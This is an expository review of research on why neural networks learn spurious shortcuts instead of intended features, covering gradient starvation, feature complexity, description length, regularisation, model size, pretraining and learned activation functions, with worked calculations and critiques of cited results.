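Tachet des Combes and colleagues introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases in which frequent features prevent a network from learning rarer features that are just as informative. They also calculated how quickly a network with one hidden layer becomes confident about each of two classes. The time this takes for a class is roughly inversely proportional to the size of its inputs multiplied by how common the class is. If one class has inputs twice as large and is three times as common as the other, the network reaches a given confidence about it roughly six times sooner. The calculation covers a very simplified case, in which each class consists of copies of one input.

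*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) extended the idea to any feature that a network learns faster than others. In its demonstration, points in a plane form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary between the crescents, using both the horizontal and vertical positions of the points. The researchers then made the problem slightly easier by moving the crescents apart until a straight line could just separate them, with a gap of 0.1. The network now learned a worse boundary, which used only the horizontal position, was nearly straight and passed very close to some of the points.

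Pezeshki and colleagues could not restore the curve with longer training, a different optimiser, other architectures or any of several standard forms of regularisation, including weight decay, which penalises large weights.

Their main theorem concerns very wide networks, which behave approximately like linear models during training. They define a feature as one of the independent directions in which the network can change its outputs. Each feature j has a strength s_j, and u_ij measures how much of it example i contains, with a positive sign if it points to the right label. The network's final reliance on the feature, after training with weight decay of strength λ, is

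z_j = (s_j² / λ) × Σ u_ij × g_i, summed over the examples

Here g_i is the pull, 1 / (1 + e^m), that example i has at the end of training. A network relies on a feature to the extent that the feature is strong and occurs in examples that still have pull.

The theorem takes two features that overlap slightly, in the sense that the same examples contain some of both. If feature 1 is stronger than feature 2, then

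dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0

Making the stronger feature stronger reduces the network's final reliance on the weaker one, even though the weaker feature and its relation to the label haven't changed. The formula for z_j shows why. The stronger feature increases the margins of the examples that contain it, which shrinks their pulls g_i, and the weaker feature depends on the same pulls. The proof covers only two features with a small overlap and relies on approximations to the training process. It supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect is in an ordinary network.

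Pezeshki and colleagues point out that starvation can also protect a network from overfitting, if the dominant feature is just as reliable in the test data.

### Spectral decoupling

Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the penalty on weights with a penalty on the scores themselves:

loss = Σ log(1 + e^(−y × f)) + (λ/2) × Σ f²

Each example now has an ideal margin, because raising its score beyond that point increases the total loss. In the researchers' equations, one example's influence on training then no longer depends on another's.

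In the two-weight model with λ = 0.1, the penalty makes 1.6 the ideal margin. Only the weights (1.6, 0) give both majority and minority examples that margin, so the best solution ignores the shortcut. Without minority examples, gradient descent stops at about (0.33, 0.65). Those weights give every training example the ideal margin, but the model still fails when a is flipped. The penalty favours rules that give every example the same score, up to sign, and a shortcut that is equally strong in every example already does that. In the crescents, the horizontal position separates some points widely and others barely, so a network must also use the vertical position to even out the scores. Spectral decoupling restored the curved boundary there.

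The table compares test accuracy with and without the penalty.

| Test | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, colour mostly reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| CelebA, worst group | 40.4% | 83.2% |
| CelebA, average | 94.6% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10, images altered to cause errors | 30.1% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-10, unaltered images | 92.8% | 92.9% |

CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces, and the task was to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of the roughly 162,000 training images (0.85%) showed blond men. Accuracy on the worst group improved greatly, to not far below the 87.8% of a method that requires a group label for each training image. But the researchers used a modified penalty for this task, with four settings to tune.

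The Colored MNIST result is harder to interpret. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time. Its colour matches the label in 90% of one part of the training data and 80% of the other, but in only 10% of the test data. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that their penalised network still learned the colour but also learned the shape, which had more influence on its predictions at test time. As evidence, they tested this network and an ordinary one on coloured images with no digit. Both followed the colour, but only the ordinary network was completely confident.

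Learning both features isn't enough to explain the 68.4% result, though. Colour is the more reliable feature in training, and when colour and shape disagree, the label matches the colour about 65% of the time. A network that used both features as well as possible would therefore follow the colour when they disagree. The penalty shrinks the best score for each image but never changes its sign, so the best penalised rule based on colour and shape would follow the colour too. The network's success therefore probably depended on the details of training, and the researchers chose its settings using the test data. They acknowledge that this is not generally legitimate and say the experiment was meant to probe how much control the method offers.

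### Relative complexity and the strength of the correlation

In the two-weight model, the shortcut has an advantage only because it is larger. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, vary how complex the two features are. Their inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. The core feature is a function of some positions, the spurious feature is a function of others, and the rest are noise. One of the functions they use is parity, here the product of d chosen positions, which becomes much harder for a network to learn as d increases. The other is the "staircase", which checks the sign of

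x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …

up to d terms. A staircase is much easier than a parity of the same length, because learning each term helps with the next.

Qiu and colleagues trained small two-layer networks on a continuous supply of new examples and measured how long they took to learn the core feature. A simpler spurious feature slowed them down more, but even one nearly as complex as the core feature caused a substantial delay. The strength of the correlation made little difference until it passed a threshold, after which the delay increased sharply. With 99% agreement, the networks still eventually learned the core feature perfectly. When data was limited, slower learning also meant worse final accuracy.

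For parity, they calculate how strongly each feature pulls on the weights at the start of training. Suppose there are 21 positions, the core feature is the parity of ten of them, the spurious feature is the parity of four others, and the two features agree at a rate ρ of 90%. By their formula, the spurious pull is then about 16 times as strong as the core pull. A network that learns only the spurious feature becomes exactly as confident as the correlation justifies, with a score of ±log(ρ / (1 − ρ)).

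The core feature then has to be learned from what remains. If ρ is 95%, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 5% on majority examples and 95% on minority examples. The majority supplies 0.95 × 0.05 of the remaining pull and the minority supplies 0.05 × 0.95, so one example in twenty now provides half the signal. The total is 0.095, compared with 0.5 for a network that has learned nothing. In general, the shortcut multiplies the pull towards the core feature by

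4ρ(1 − ρ)

| Agreement (ρ) | Remaining pull towards the core feature |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 4% |

The factor barely changes at first and then falls steeply, which may partly explain the threshold in the experiments. Qiu and colleagues offer two other explanations. The spurious feature starts with the stronger pull only if the correlation is high enough, and it is harder to unlearn at high correlations.

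A simpler shortcut does more damage because the network learns it sooner, which weakens the pull toward the core feature for more of training. The factor that reduces this pull never reaches zero while any counterexamples remain. But its derivation assumes that the network has learned the shortcut fully and nothing else, and that separate parts of the network learn the shortcut and the core feature.

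The experiments gave some support for that separation. Most hidden units specialised in either the spurious positions or the core positions, and the units specialising in the spurious feature mostly kept doing so after the network had learned the core feature. This helps explain why refitting the last layer works so well on Waterbirds, because refitting mainly reduces the weight on units that respond to the spurious feature.

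Networks forgot the spurious feature only when the correlation was weak, at around 60% agreement. Qiu and colleagues write that the ideal reliance on this feature falls to zero as confidence in the core feature grows without limit, but their formula for the loss implies that it only halves, from log(ρ / (1 − ρ)) to ½ log(ρ / (1 − ρ)). For 95% agreement, the lower value is 1.47, which is where the shortcut's contribution settles in the two-weight model. The shortcut's share of the total score shrinks towards zero, but minimising cross-entropy does not drive its contribution to zero.

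Networks also do not always learn the shortcut before the core feature. In the parity experiments the two phases were clearly separate, but with staircases the network learned both features at the same time. Qiu and colleagues found that training curves on Waterbirds and on collages of digits and photographs resembled those on their artificial data, but they acknowledge that the two features may be less separate in real data.

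### When a stronger imbalance helps

Weakening the correlation can make the core feature harder to learn, contrary to what these results suggest. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) reports this effect in small transformers. Each input is a sequence of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the label is whether their sum is odd or even. The shortcut is whether the largest number is odd or even. The researchers trained each model on 16,384 sequences in which the shortcut was right 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, and repeated this from 30 random starting points. They counted a run as a success if the model ever correctly classified all 2,048 sequences in a test set where the shortcut was always wrong.

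| Model | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| 1 layer, 2 attention heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| 2 layers, 1 attention head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| 2 layers, 2 attention heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

(An attention head is a component that combines information from different positions.) A stronger correlation mostly kept one-layer models from getting past the shortcut, but it made two-layer models much more likely to learn the sum. The two-layer models first learned the shortcut and failed on nearly every sequence that contradicted it. Many of them then learned the sum, after between a few hundred and more than 10,000 passes through the data. The same thing happened when the shortcut was the first number in the sequence instead of the largest.

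Chou and Hoang attribute this to "shortcut saturation". Once the model handles the majority examples with confidence, they stop influencing training, and the minority examples can reorganise the network if it has enough capacity. Chou and Hoang measured the ratio of the minority's influence to the majority's at the end of training. In the two-layer, two-head models, it was 16.8 with 90% agreement, compared with about 1 in the balanced case.

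The ratio is weaker evidence than it looks. When a model has stopped learning, the total pulls of the two groups must cancel, so with nine majority examples for each minority example, the average minority example has to pull nine times as hard. The trapped models with one layer and one head had a ratio of 8.8, and the two groups pulled in almost exactly opposite directions. A permanently stuck model should therefore have a high ratio. Chou and Hoang treat 9 as a minimum and describe their evidence as correlational.

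Their experiments with three labels are hard to reconcile with saturation. The label was the remainder when the sum is divided by 3, and the shortcut was the remainder when the first number is divided by 3. When the shortcut was right a third of the time, it carried no information, and none of the two-layer, two-head models succeeded. When it was right half the time, 90% succeeded, and when it was right 15% of the time, 93% did. A model that relies on the shortcut can give any label a probability of at most 50% when the shortcut is right half the time, and about 43% when it is right 15% of the time, so no group of examples could have reached the near-zero loss that saturation requires.

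Another explanation fits both sets of results. The sum is hard to learn from balanced data because no single number helps predict it. An imbalance in either direction links one number to the label, which gives the model something it can learn first. Since that number is part of the sum, learning to use it may help the model learn the rest, as the early terms of a staircase do. Qiu and colleagues' shortcuts used different positions from the core feature, so they couldn't help in this way. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

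It would also limit the finding to tasks whose intended rule is too hard to learn even without a shortcut. When Chou and Hoang used smaller numbers, from 0 to 10, the two-layer, two-head models succeeded in every run with balanced data, so an imbalance was unnecessary. When the three-label task used the largest number as the shortcut, these models succeeded in at most 27% of runs, and a one-layer model did better than any two-layer one. On Waterbirds, networks trained on balanced data already do well on the worst group.

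The successes also often did not last. With stronger weight decay, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head models reached a perfect score at 90% agreement, but 15 of those 21 later went back to relying almost entirely on the shortcut. Without a test set on which the shortcut fails, a developer would not know when to stop training.

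## How data, regularisation and model size change which feature is learned

Marty and colleagues propose a way to predict whether ten times as much data, a stronger penalty or a larger model would change which rule is learned. They use two quantities for each candidate rule: the number of bits needed to describe it, and the number of bits per training example needed to correct its errors. The description length is fixed, but the total number of bits for corrections grows with the data, so the rule that needs the fewest bits overall can change as the training set grows.

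### The cost of a rule and the cost of its errors

To transmit a list of labels, someone can send a rule that predicts them, followed by whatever corrections the receiver needs. Under the minimum description length principle, the best rule is the one that makes the whole message shortest. For a rule p and N examples, the expected length of the message, leaving out a part that is the same for every rule, is

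L(p) + N × D(p)

L(p) is the description length of the rule. D(p) is the average number of extra bits the rule needs per label compared with the best possible predictor. This form of the principle allows errors but penalises them, whereas the strict form that Yang and colleagues use considers only rules that fit all the data.

Suppose a network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals can learn one of three rules. The shortcut uses a crude marker in the image. The intended rule uses the appearance of the lungs. The third rule also uses the lungs, but it identifies the hospital from many faint traces in the image and adjusts its prediction to that hospital's pneumonia rate. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

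| Rule | Description length | Excess bits per example | Total at N = 1,000 | Total at N = 100,000 | Total at N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 100 | 0.20 | 300 | 20,100 | 200,100 |
| Intended rule | 2,000 | 0.05 | 2,050 | 7,000 | 52,000 |
| Lungs and hospital traces | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The intended rule becomes cheaper than the shortcut when its better predictions have paid for its extra length:

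N = (2,000 − 100) / (0.20 − 0.05) ≈ 12,700

The intended rule stops giving the shortest total description at N = (20,000 − 2,000) / 0.05 = 360,000, where the third rule's shorter encoding of the data makes up for its extra length. Between those two sizes, a learner that minimised total description length would choose the intended rule.

Below 12,700 examples, the learner has too little data to justify the intended rule, so its preference for simplicity leads it to the shortcut. Above 360,000, it has enough data to justify the third rule, which is the most accurate on X-rays from the same hospitals but may make the wrong adjustments at a new one. With fewer examples, the preference for simplicity keeps the learner from adopting this rule. Marty and colleagues therefore suggest that limiting the amount of training data can sometimes make a model more robust.

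There isn't always a range of dataset sizes in which the learner picks the intended rule. If that rule took more than about 15,000 bits in this example, it would never give the shortest total description, and the learner would go straight from the shortcut to the third rule at about 99,500 examples. If the shortcut is perfect, the intended rule doesn't encode the data in fewer bits, so the learner never switches to it.

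Data variety affects both limits. Adding hospitals where the crude marker is misleading makes the shortcut fit the data worse, so the learner abandons it sooner. Each added hospital also gives the learner more traces to learn, which lengthens the third rule and should delay the switch to it.

In the "95%" version of Waterbirds, knowing the background leaves an average of about 0.24 bits of uncertainty per label, or roughly 1,170 bits over all 4,795 training images. If the bird's appearance determined every label, a learner of this kind would use it only if the rule for recognising birds were less than 1,170 bits longer than the rule for recognising water. A network that starts from random weights probably needs far more bits than that to learn what waterbirds look like. With ten times as many images, the limit would rise to about 11,700 bits.

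### A test with coloured digits

To test whether networks behave like this, Marty and colleagues made images of handwritten digits and trained a small network to sort them into digits below 5 and digits of 5 or more. They compared the training-set size at which the compression account predicts a switch between features with the size at which trained networks switched. They estimated each rule's length by prequential coding and used a shuffling test like that of Shah and colleagues to find which feature the networks relied on.

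The first set-up tested the lower limit. The digit's shape matched the label in every image and its colour matched in 75% of them, so a rule based on colour needed about 0.81 extra bits per image. Networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on shape when trained on more.

The second set-up tested the upper limit. The images came from two equally common sources. In one, red meant 5 or more, and in the other, green did, so colour was useless to a network that didn't know the source. A column of 32 black or white pixels at the edge of each image was a watermark identifying the source, but each source had 50 random patterns, which the network had to memorise. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels before assigning the colours. Shape could therefore predict at most 85% of the labels, while watermark and colour together could predict them all. Reliance on shape peaked at intermediate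 training-set sizes, then fell as the networks switched to the watermark.

Across all the variations they tried, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Making the colour less reliable brought the switch to shape forward. Making the shape less reliable brought the switch to the watermark forward, and adding watermark patterns delayed it. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction for this last effect, but it conflicts with both the text and the theory.)

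The researchers also report that the points lie close to the line where prediction equals observation, which is stronger evidence than a correlation, since a correlation shows only that the two numbers rise and fall together. The match is less close around each switch because the account predicts that a learner switches from one feature to another at a single point, while real networks switch gradually and use both features for a time.

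The main limitation is that each candidate rule uses a separate set of features. Features in real data overlap, and a network can combine several partly reliable ones, as Scimeca and colleagues found with faces. The networks were also very small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, because estimating description lengths takes a lot of computation.

In Shah and colleagues' noisy-slab experiment, the networks memorised a list of exceptions instead of learning a slab rule, even though the rule is much shorter on paper. The relevant length is the number of bits this particular network needs to learn the rule, so the result fits the account if learning a slab takes more than the 4,000 or so bits that the exceptions take. Shah and colleagues didn't measure whether it does.

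### How a penalty on weights creates reliance

Developers rarely minimise a description length directly, and more often regularise a model by penalising large weights. Simone Bombari and Marco Mondelli show in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* that this penalty can encourage a model to use features it doesn't need, although one might expect it to discourage this.

In their setting, the label is a weighted sum of core measurements plus random noise. The spurious measurements don't affect the label but are correlated with the core ones. They fit a linear model by ridge regression, which minimises the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. To measure the model's reliance on the spurious part, they replace an input's core part with that of an unrelated input, then calculate the covariance between the model's output and the original label. With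 a photograph of a boat, they would replace the boat with a random object, keep the blue water, and check whether the output still tends towards "boat".

With no penalty and at least as many examples as weights, the model's reliance on the spurious measurements is zero on average over the noise in the labels. These measurements add no information about the label beyond what the core ones provide, so their best-fitting weights differ from zero only by chance. With a penalty, the average reliance is no longer zero.

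Consider one core and one spurious feature, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of α between them, and a true weight of 1 on the core feature. The general formula that Bombari and Mondelli derive then reduces to

reliance = α²τ / ((1 + τ)² − α²)

Here τ is the effective strength of the penalty. It rises with λ and is close to λ when there are many more examples than weights. The theorem concerns inputs with many features, so the two-feature case is only an illustration. The table uses a correlation of 0.9.

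| Effective penalty τ | Weight on core feature | Weight on spurious feature | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The penalty has this effect because it is smaller when the weight is split between two similar features than when it is all on one. A weight of 0.5 on each feature has a sum of squares of 0.5, compared with 1 for a weight of 1 on the core feature alone. Because the two features are so alike, splitting the weight adds only 0.05 to the average squared error.

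Reliance on the spurious feature falls again beyond τ = 0.44, but only because a strong penalty shrinks every weight. That feature's share of the total weight keeps rising, from about a quarter at τ = 0.1 to nearly half at τ = 10.

A penalty still helps on familiar data because it limits how much the model fits noise in the labels. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under some conditions, including enough examples relative to weights, the λ with the lowest in-distribution error is above zero and lies in the range where reliance on the spurious feature still rises with λ. A developer who chooses λ by its error on held-out data, as is usual, will therefore get a model that relies on that feature to some extent.

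The effect is stronger when the spurious feature is simple, meaning that most of its variation lies along a few directions. The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs of boats and trucks by altering the backgrounds to spread their variation more evenly over all directions. As the variation became more even, the model relied less on the background and its error on familiar images rose.

Large models can behave as if they had a penalty even when nobody has added one. The researchers study a model with a wide layer of units whose random weights stay fixed, followed by output weights that training adjusts. They prove that when the number of units is much larger than the number of examples, this model makes nearly the same predictions as ridge regression with

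λ = (input length / number of examples) × (strength of the units' non-linear part / strength of their linear part)

With inputs of 800 numbers, 2,000 examples and tanh units, this implicit λ was about 0.05, and the model relied on the spurious feature without any explicit penalty. With units much closer to linear, λ was about 0.005 and the model barely relied on that feature. An ordinary two-layer network trained on coloured digits, or on the boats and trucks, also kept using the spurious feature with almost no penalty.

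The implicit penalty shrinks as examples are added, so more data reduces reliance on the spurious feature, as it does below the first switching point in the compression account. There is no second switching point here because the core measurements already contain all the available information about the label. The result for unpenalised regression also depends on the label being a linear function of the core measurements. If the relation were curved, a linear model would fit it imperfectly, and a correlated spurious feature could reduce the remaining error even with λ = 0.

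### Memorised exceptions in large models

A developer who knows which training examples belong to a minority group can give those examples more weight. In their 2020 study of large models, Sagawa and colleagues divided each example's loss by its group's share of the data, so that all four groups had equal influence. This worked for small models but failed for large ones.

On CelebA's hair-colour task, increasing the width of a ResNet-10 from 1 to 96 reduced the training error to zero and improved the average test error, but raised the worst-group test error from 25.6% to above 60%. On Waterbirds, a linear classifier trained on random combinations of the outputs of a fixed ResNet-18 had its lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, with 90 combinations. Among models large enough to fit every training image, the lowest was 42.4%.

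The small models couldn't fit all the training data, so ignoring a heavily weighted minority would have greatly increased their training loss. A large model can fit the minority examples by memorising them. Once a linear model can fit all its training data, long training also leads to the same maximum-margin solution however the examples are weighted.

An extension of the earlier two-weight model, with its core feature of size 1 and spurious feature of size 2, shows when memorising is cheaper. Give every example some private detail, such as the exact arrangement of leaves in a photograph, that no other example shares, and let the squared size of this detail be 100. A model that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1, so its squared weights add up to 1. A model that uses only the spurious feature needs a weight of 0.5 on it, plus enough weight on the private details of the m exceptions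 to correct them. Its total is

0.25 + 4m / 100

With 200 examples and 10 exceptions, the shortcut with memorised exceptions has the lower total, at 0.65. A mixture of the two approaches has the lowest total of all, but it misclassifies new minority examples, giving them a margin of about −0.15. With 800 examples and 40 exceptions, the shortcut's total rises to 1.85, and the mixture with the lowest total classifies new minority examples correctly, with a margin of about 0.31. The correlation is equally strong in both cases, but memorising four times as many exceptions adds too much to the shortcut's total.

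Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) demonstrate the role of private details directly in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*. Their spurious feature was five times as large as the core one and agreed with the label 90% of the time. Without private details, a model first learned the spurious feature and then shifted to the core one. When they added private details, the model memorised the exceptions to the spurious correlation and never shifted. They conclude that the harm comes mainly from the combination of a spurious correlation and memorisation.

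The core feature in that example is at a disadvantage because it is small, whereas Sagawa and colleagues analyse one that is noisy. In their model, the sum of squared weights needed to use the spurious feature grows with the number of minority examples, while the sum needed to use the core feature grows with the total number of examples, because a noisy core feature gives the wrong answer for some examples in every group. If 100 of 10,000 examples are exceptions to the shortcut, and the core feature is wrong for 10% of all examples, a model that uses the shortcut has to memorise 100 examples, while one that uses the core feature has to memorise 1,000. Their theorem shows that a sufficiently large model can then have a worst-group error of at least two thirds, but it applies only when the majority makes up more than 99.9% of the data.

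Their simulations, in which the majority made up as little as 90% of the data, support the same explanation. Larger models did worse on the minority only when the majority was large and the spurious feature was at least as informative as the core one. When they replaced the spurious feature with noise, larger models did better on every group.

Discarding data also worked, as the explanation predicts. Sagawa and colleagues removed majority examples at random until all groups were equally large, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training set. A network that relies on the core feature then has fewer noisy majority examples to memorise. A large network trained on the remaining data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network, and its average error was about the same.

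### Larger models in ordinary training

Sagawa and colleagues found that without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every model size. Reweighting helped the smaller models, but this benefit disappeared in the larger ones. These results therefore don't show that larger models rely on shortcuts more in general.

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, tested ordinary training more widely. They varied the depth and width of several image networks and of BERT, a language model, on Waterbirds, two CelebA tasks and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and negation words such as "not" are the spurious feature. Larger models were never clearly worse on the worst group. When the networks started from random weights, size made little difference. When they started from pretrained weights, which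 had already been trained on another large dataset, larger models did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but size had no significant effect on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error of a pretrained ResNet-152 was about 18% lower than that of a ResNet-18.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that the benefit of larger pretrained models also depends on how developers balance the labels. Only 15% of CelebA images show blond hair, for example, so developers commonly show a network those images more often or give them more weight. On CelebA and on CivilComments, a set of online comments labeled as toxic or not, both methods raised worst-group accuracy early in training, but it later fell to about the level without balancing. The researchers think the networks overfitted the few blond men, whose images they were shown repeatedly, which would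 be the same memorisation with a different cause. Larger models generally helped, but only with a balancing method that suited the dataset.

The largest comparison so far gives little reason to expect size alone to make a model robust. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models that learn from images paired with text. These models can do a new task without further training by comparing a picture with descriptions such as "a photo of a jeep car". The paper measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars. UrbanCars images show a city or country car pasted onto a city or country background, with an object such as a traffic light or a cow as a second misleading cue.

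In the table, a rank correlation of 1 would mean that larger models always performed better, and 0 would mean that there was no relation between size and performance. The last column gives the average change in 26 comparisons between a larger and a smaller model that were otherwise alike.

| Test | Correlation with model size | Correlation with amount of training data | Change from a larger model |
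|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, average | 0.68 | 0.59 | +2.6 points |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.48 | 0.57 | −0.6 points |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 0.05 | 0.41 | −4.2 points |

The 4.2-point fall on UrbanCars is weak evidence that greater model size does harm, since accuracy rose in 12 of the comparisons and fell in 13. There is better evidence that size brings no dependable gain. The amount and quality of training data remained useful predictors. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered set of about two billion image-text pairs, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, while those trained on an unfiltered set of similar size averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to filtering alone. That claim is too strong, because the averages cover different architectures and the makers of DFNDR-2B did more to the data than filter it. However, comparisons with the architecture held fixed showed a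 gap in the same direction. Low worst-group accuracy can have causes other than shortcuts, such as difficulty in telling a compact car from a jeep.

A small test on language models had a similar result. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compares versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same examples of how to respond to users. All three learned accidental patterns in those examples. The smallest did so most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size.

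### What pretraining changes

In the compression account, pretraining affects which rule is learned by changing how many bits each rule takes to describe. A network already trained on many kinds of images contains much of what it needs to recognise a bird, so it can learn the rest of the rule from few labeled examples. If pretraining cut the intended rule in the X-ray example from 2,000 bits to 400, the learner would switch from the shortcut to the intended rule at 2,000 examples instead of 12,700.

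The same reasoning implies a risk that pretraining also reduces the number of bits needed to recognise faint traces of a hospital. If pretraining cut the third rule from 20,000 bits to 4,000, the learner would switch to that rule at 72,000 examples instead of 360,000. Marty and colleagues say only that pretraining makes complex solutions accessible with less data, and some complex solutions are unintended.

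*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) measured part of this effect in versions of the language model RoBERTa pretrained on different amounts of text. For each version, the study calculated how many bits it takes to send the labels of a grammatical task to someone who has the model's internal representation of each sentence. The total fell as the amount of text increased, and it fell early for grammatical features. The part of the total that describes the classifier's rule was usually smallest for a model with no pretraining, because classifiers built on that model could barely learn the features and so had hardly any rule to describe. That result is therefore not good evidence against the compression account.

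Large-scale pretraining is also associated with better results on Waterbirds. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% for a large convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-22k, an extended version of ImageNet, and cites 89.3% for a vision transformer pretrained on the same images. Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 60.0%. For text, *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) argues that learning to fill in hidden words from their context makes a model less dependent on individual words that happen to correlate with a label.

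In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) find that pretraining helps a model cope with kinds of input that its later training data lacked, but does not stop it from using a spurious correlation within those data. Their argument begins with a linear classifier trained by gradient descent. If the training loss has a minimum, the data determine the final weights in every direction in which the training inputs vary. Pretraining can change only the starting weights here, and these affect the final weights only in directions in which the training inputs don't vary.

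By this argument, pretraining should matter in the "100%" version of Waterbirds, where each type of bird always appears on the same type of background in training, but not in the "95%" version, where all four combinations occur. The researchers tested a case like the 95% version by tinting ImageNet photographs so that the tint correlated with the label in training but not in the test. Pretrained vision transformers were hardly more robust to the loss of this correlation than the same network trained from scratch. They were much more robust to random tints or upside-down images, which were absent from training.

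This is partly compatible with the good results on Waterbirds because the studies measure different things. Cohen-Wang and colleagues count only the improvement beyond what a model's accuracy on familiar data would predict, so they don't count gains from pretraining that makes a network more accurate everywhere, including on the minority group. The theorem also leaves out memorisation. A large network trained on only 56 waterbirds on land can either recognise those birds or memorise them, so the training data don't determine which solution it learns. Pretraining could affect which it does by making birds easier to recognise.

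In their last experiment, they fine-tuned a pretrained model to recognise hair colour using 64 CelebA images, carefully chosen so that the shortcut, gender, no longer predicted the label. The resulting model was more robust than one fine-tuned on the entire CelebA training set. So few images were enough because the model had already learned most of what it needed during pretraining. A network starting from random weights could hardly have learned the task from 64 images.

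## Tasks that need more complexity than networks readily supply

A preference for simple functions can make a network inaccurate even when its training data contain no obvious shortcut. If the right answer changes abruptly or often with the input, a network that favours smooth functions may fit its training examples and still predict new ones badly. Researchers have tested this by changing how much complexity a network favours while keeping the data and the training algorithm the same.

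### Learned activation functions

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney and colleagues altered networks' preference for simplicity by changing the activation function, the component that had mattered most in their study of random networks. They used a two-level procedure to design a new function for each dataset. Each function consists of straight segments joining about 50 points. The procedure sets the height of each point, so the function can be smooth, wavy or jagged.

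The inner level trains a network in the usual way while the activation function stays fixed. The outer level tests that network on held-out examples and adjusts the function to reduce the error. The procedure then repeats with new random weights and a new data split, which keeps the function from adapting to one network. Finally, the researchers freeze the function and train new networks with it. They compare these with ReLU networks, using total variation to measure the complexity of both. The networks were small and fully connected, and a single laptop was enough for all the experiments.

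### Two tasks on the same images

The learned functions hardly helped on four standard image-classification datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. When the procedure started from ReLU, it converged on a smooth curve much like GeLU, a widely used variant of ReLU. When it started from a flat line, it found a wave-like function that did about as well. ReLU's preference for simplicity therefore seems to suit these tasks. Teney and colleagues think this is because the field chose its standard components largely by trial and error on images.

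They then used the same images for regression, in which the network outputs a single number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven. An answer counts as correct if the nearest class number is the right one. Regression needs a more abrupt function than classification does, because a handwritten 1 can look much like a 7, yet the output has to jump from 1 to 7. A classifier has a separate score for each digit, so a small change in two of the scores is enough to change its answer.

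The table shows test accuracy on the regression task for networks with four hidden layers.

| Images | ReLU | Function learned for these images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.7% | 79.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| SVHN | 42.9% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.1% | 22.6% |

The networks with learned activation functions were more complex, and accuracy rose with complexity in regression but not in classification. In a check with smaller networks on Fashion-MNIST, ReLU reached 53.1% accuracy, while the learned functions averaged 56.6% over repeated searches and the best reached 57.2%. This suggests that the gain from learned functions was not luck. Complexity does not fully explain the differences in accuracy, because on SVHN, ReLU networks and networks with learned functions differed in accuracy even when they were equally complex.

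### Tables of data

Neural networks have often done worse than decision trees on tables of data. This was still a common finding in 2025, when Teney and colleagues published a comparison of the two on 16 real classification datasets. They used boosted trees, a method that combines many trees and trains each new one to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

Ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than the trees. The researchers closed the gap in two ways: by learning an activation function, and by using tanh units and tuning one constant that multiplies each unit's input. The tanh result is more direct evidence about complexity because the constant mainly controls how sharply the network's output can change.

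Networks with a separate learned function for each column of the table did best, and sometimes beat the trees. Part of that gain may come from the networks' closer resemblance to trees rather than from their added complexity. A decision tree splits on one column at a time, so its decision boundaries run parallel to the axes, and applying a separate function to each column gives a network similar boundaries.

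The best level of complexity also varied between datasets. On some, accuracy peaked at low complexity, and ReLU did nearly as well as any other function. On others, accuracy peaked at a much higher complexity, and the learned functions helped more.

### Modular arithmetic

Adding two numbers modulo 27 means taking the remainder when their sum is divided by 27. The networks trained on 80% of the 729 possible input pairs. ReLU networks often show "grokking" on such tasks, meaning they fit the training pairs early but start to get new pairs right only after much more training. With a learned activation function, networks reached high test accuracy about ten times sooner, and the delay almost disappeared. The learned function resembled a sine wave, which suits an operation whose answers repeat every 27 steps.

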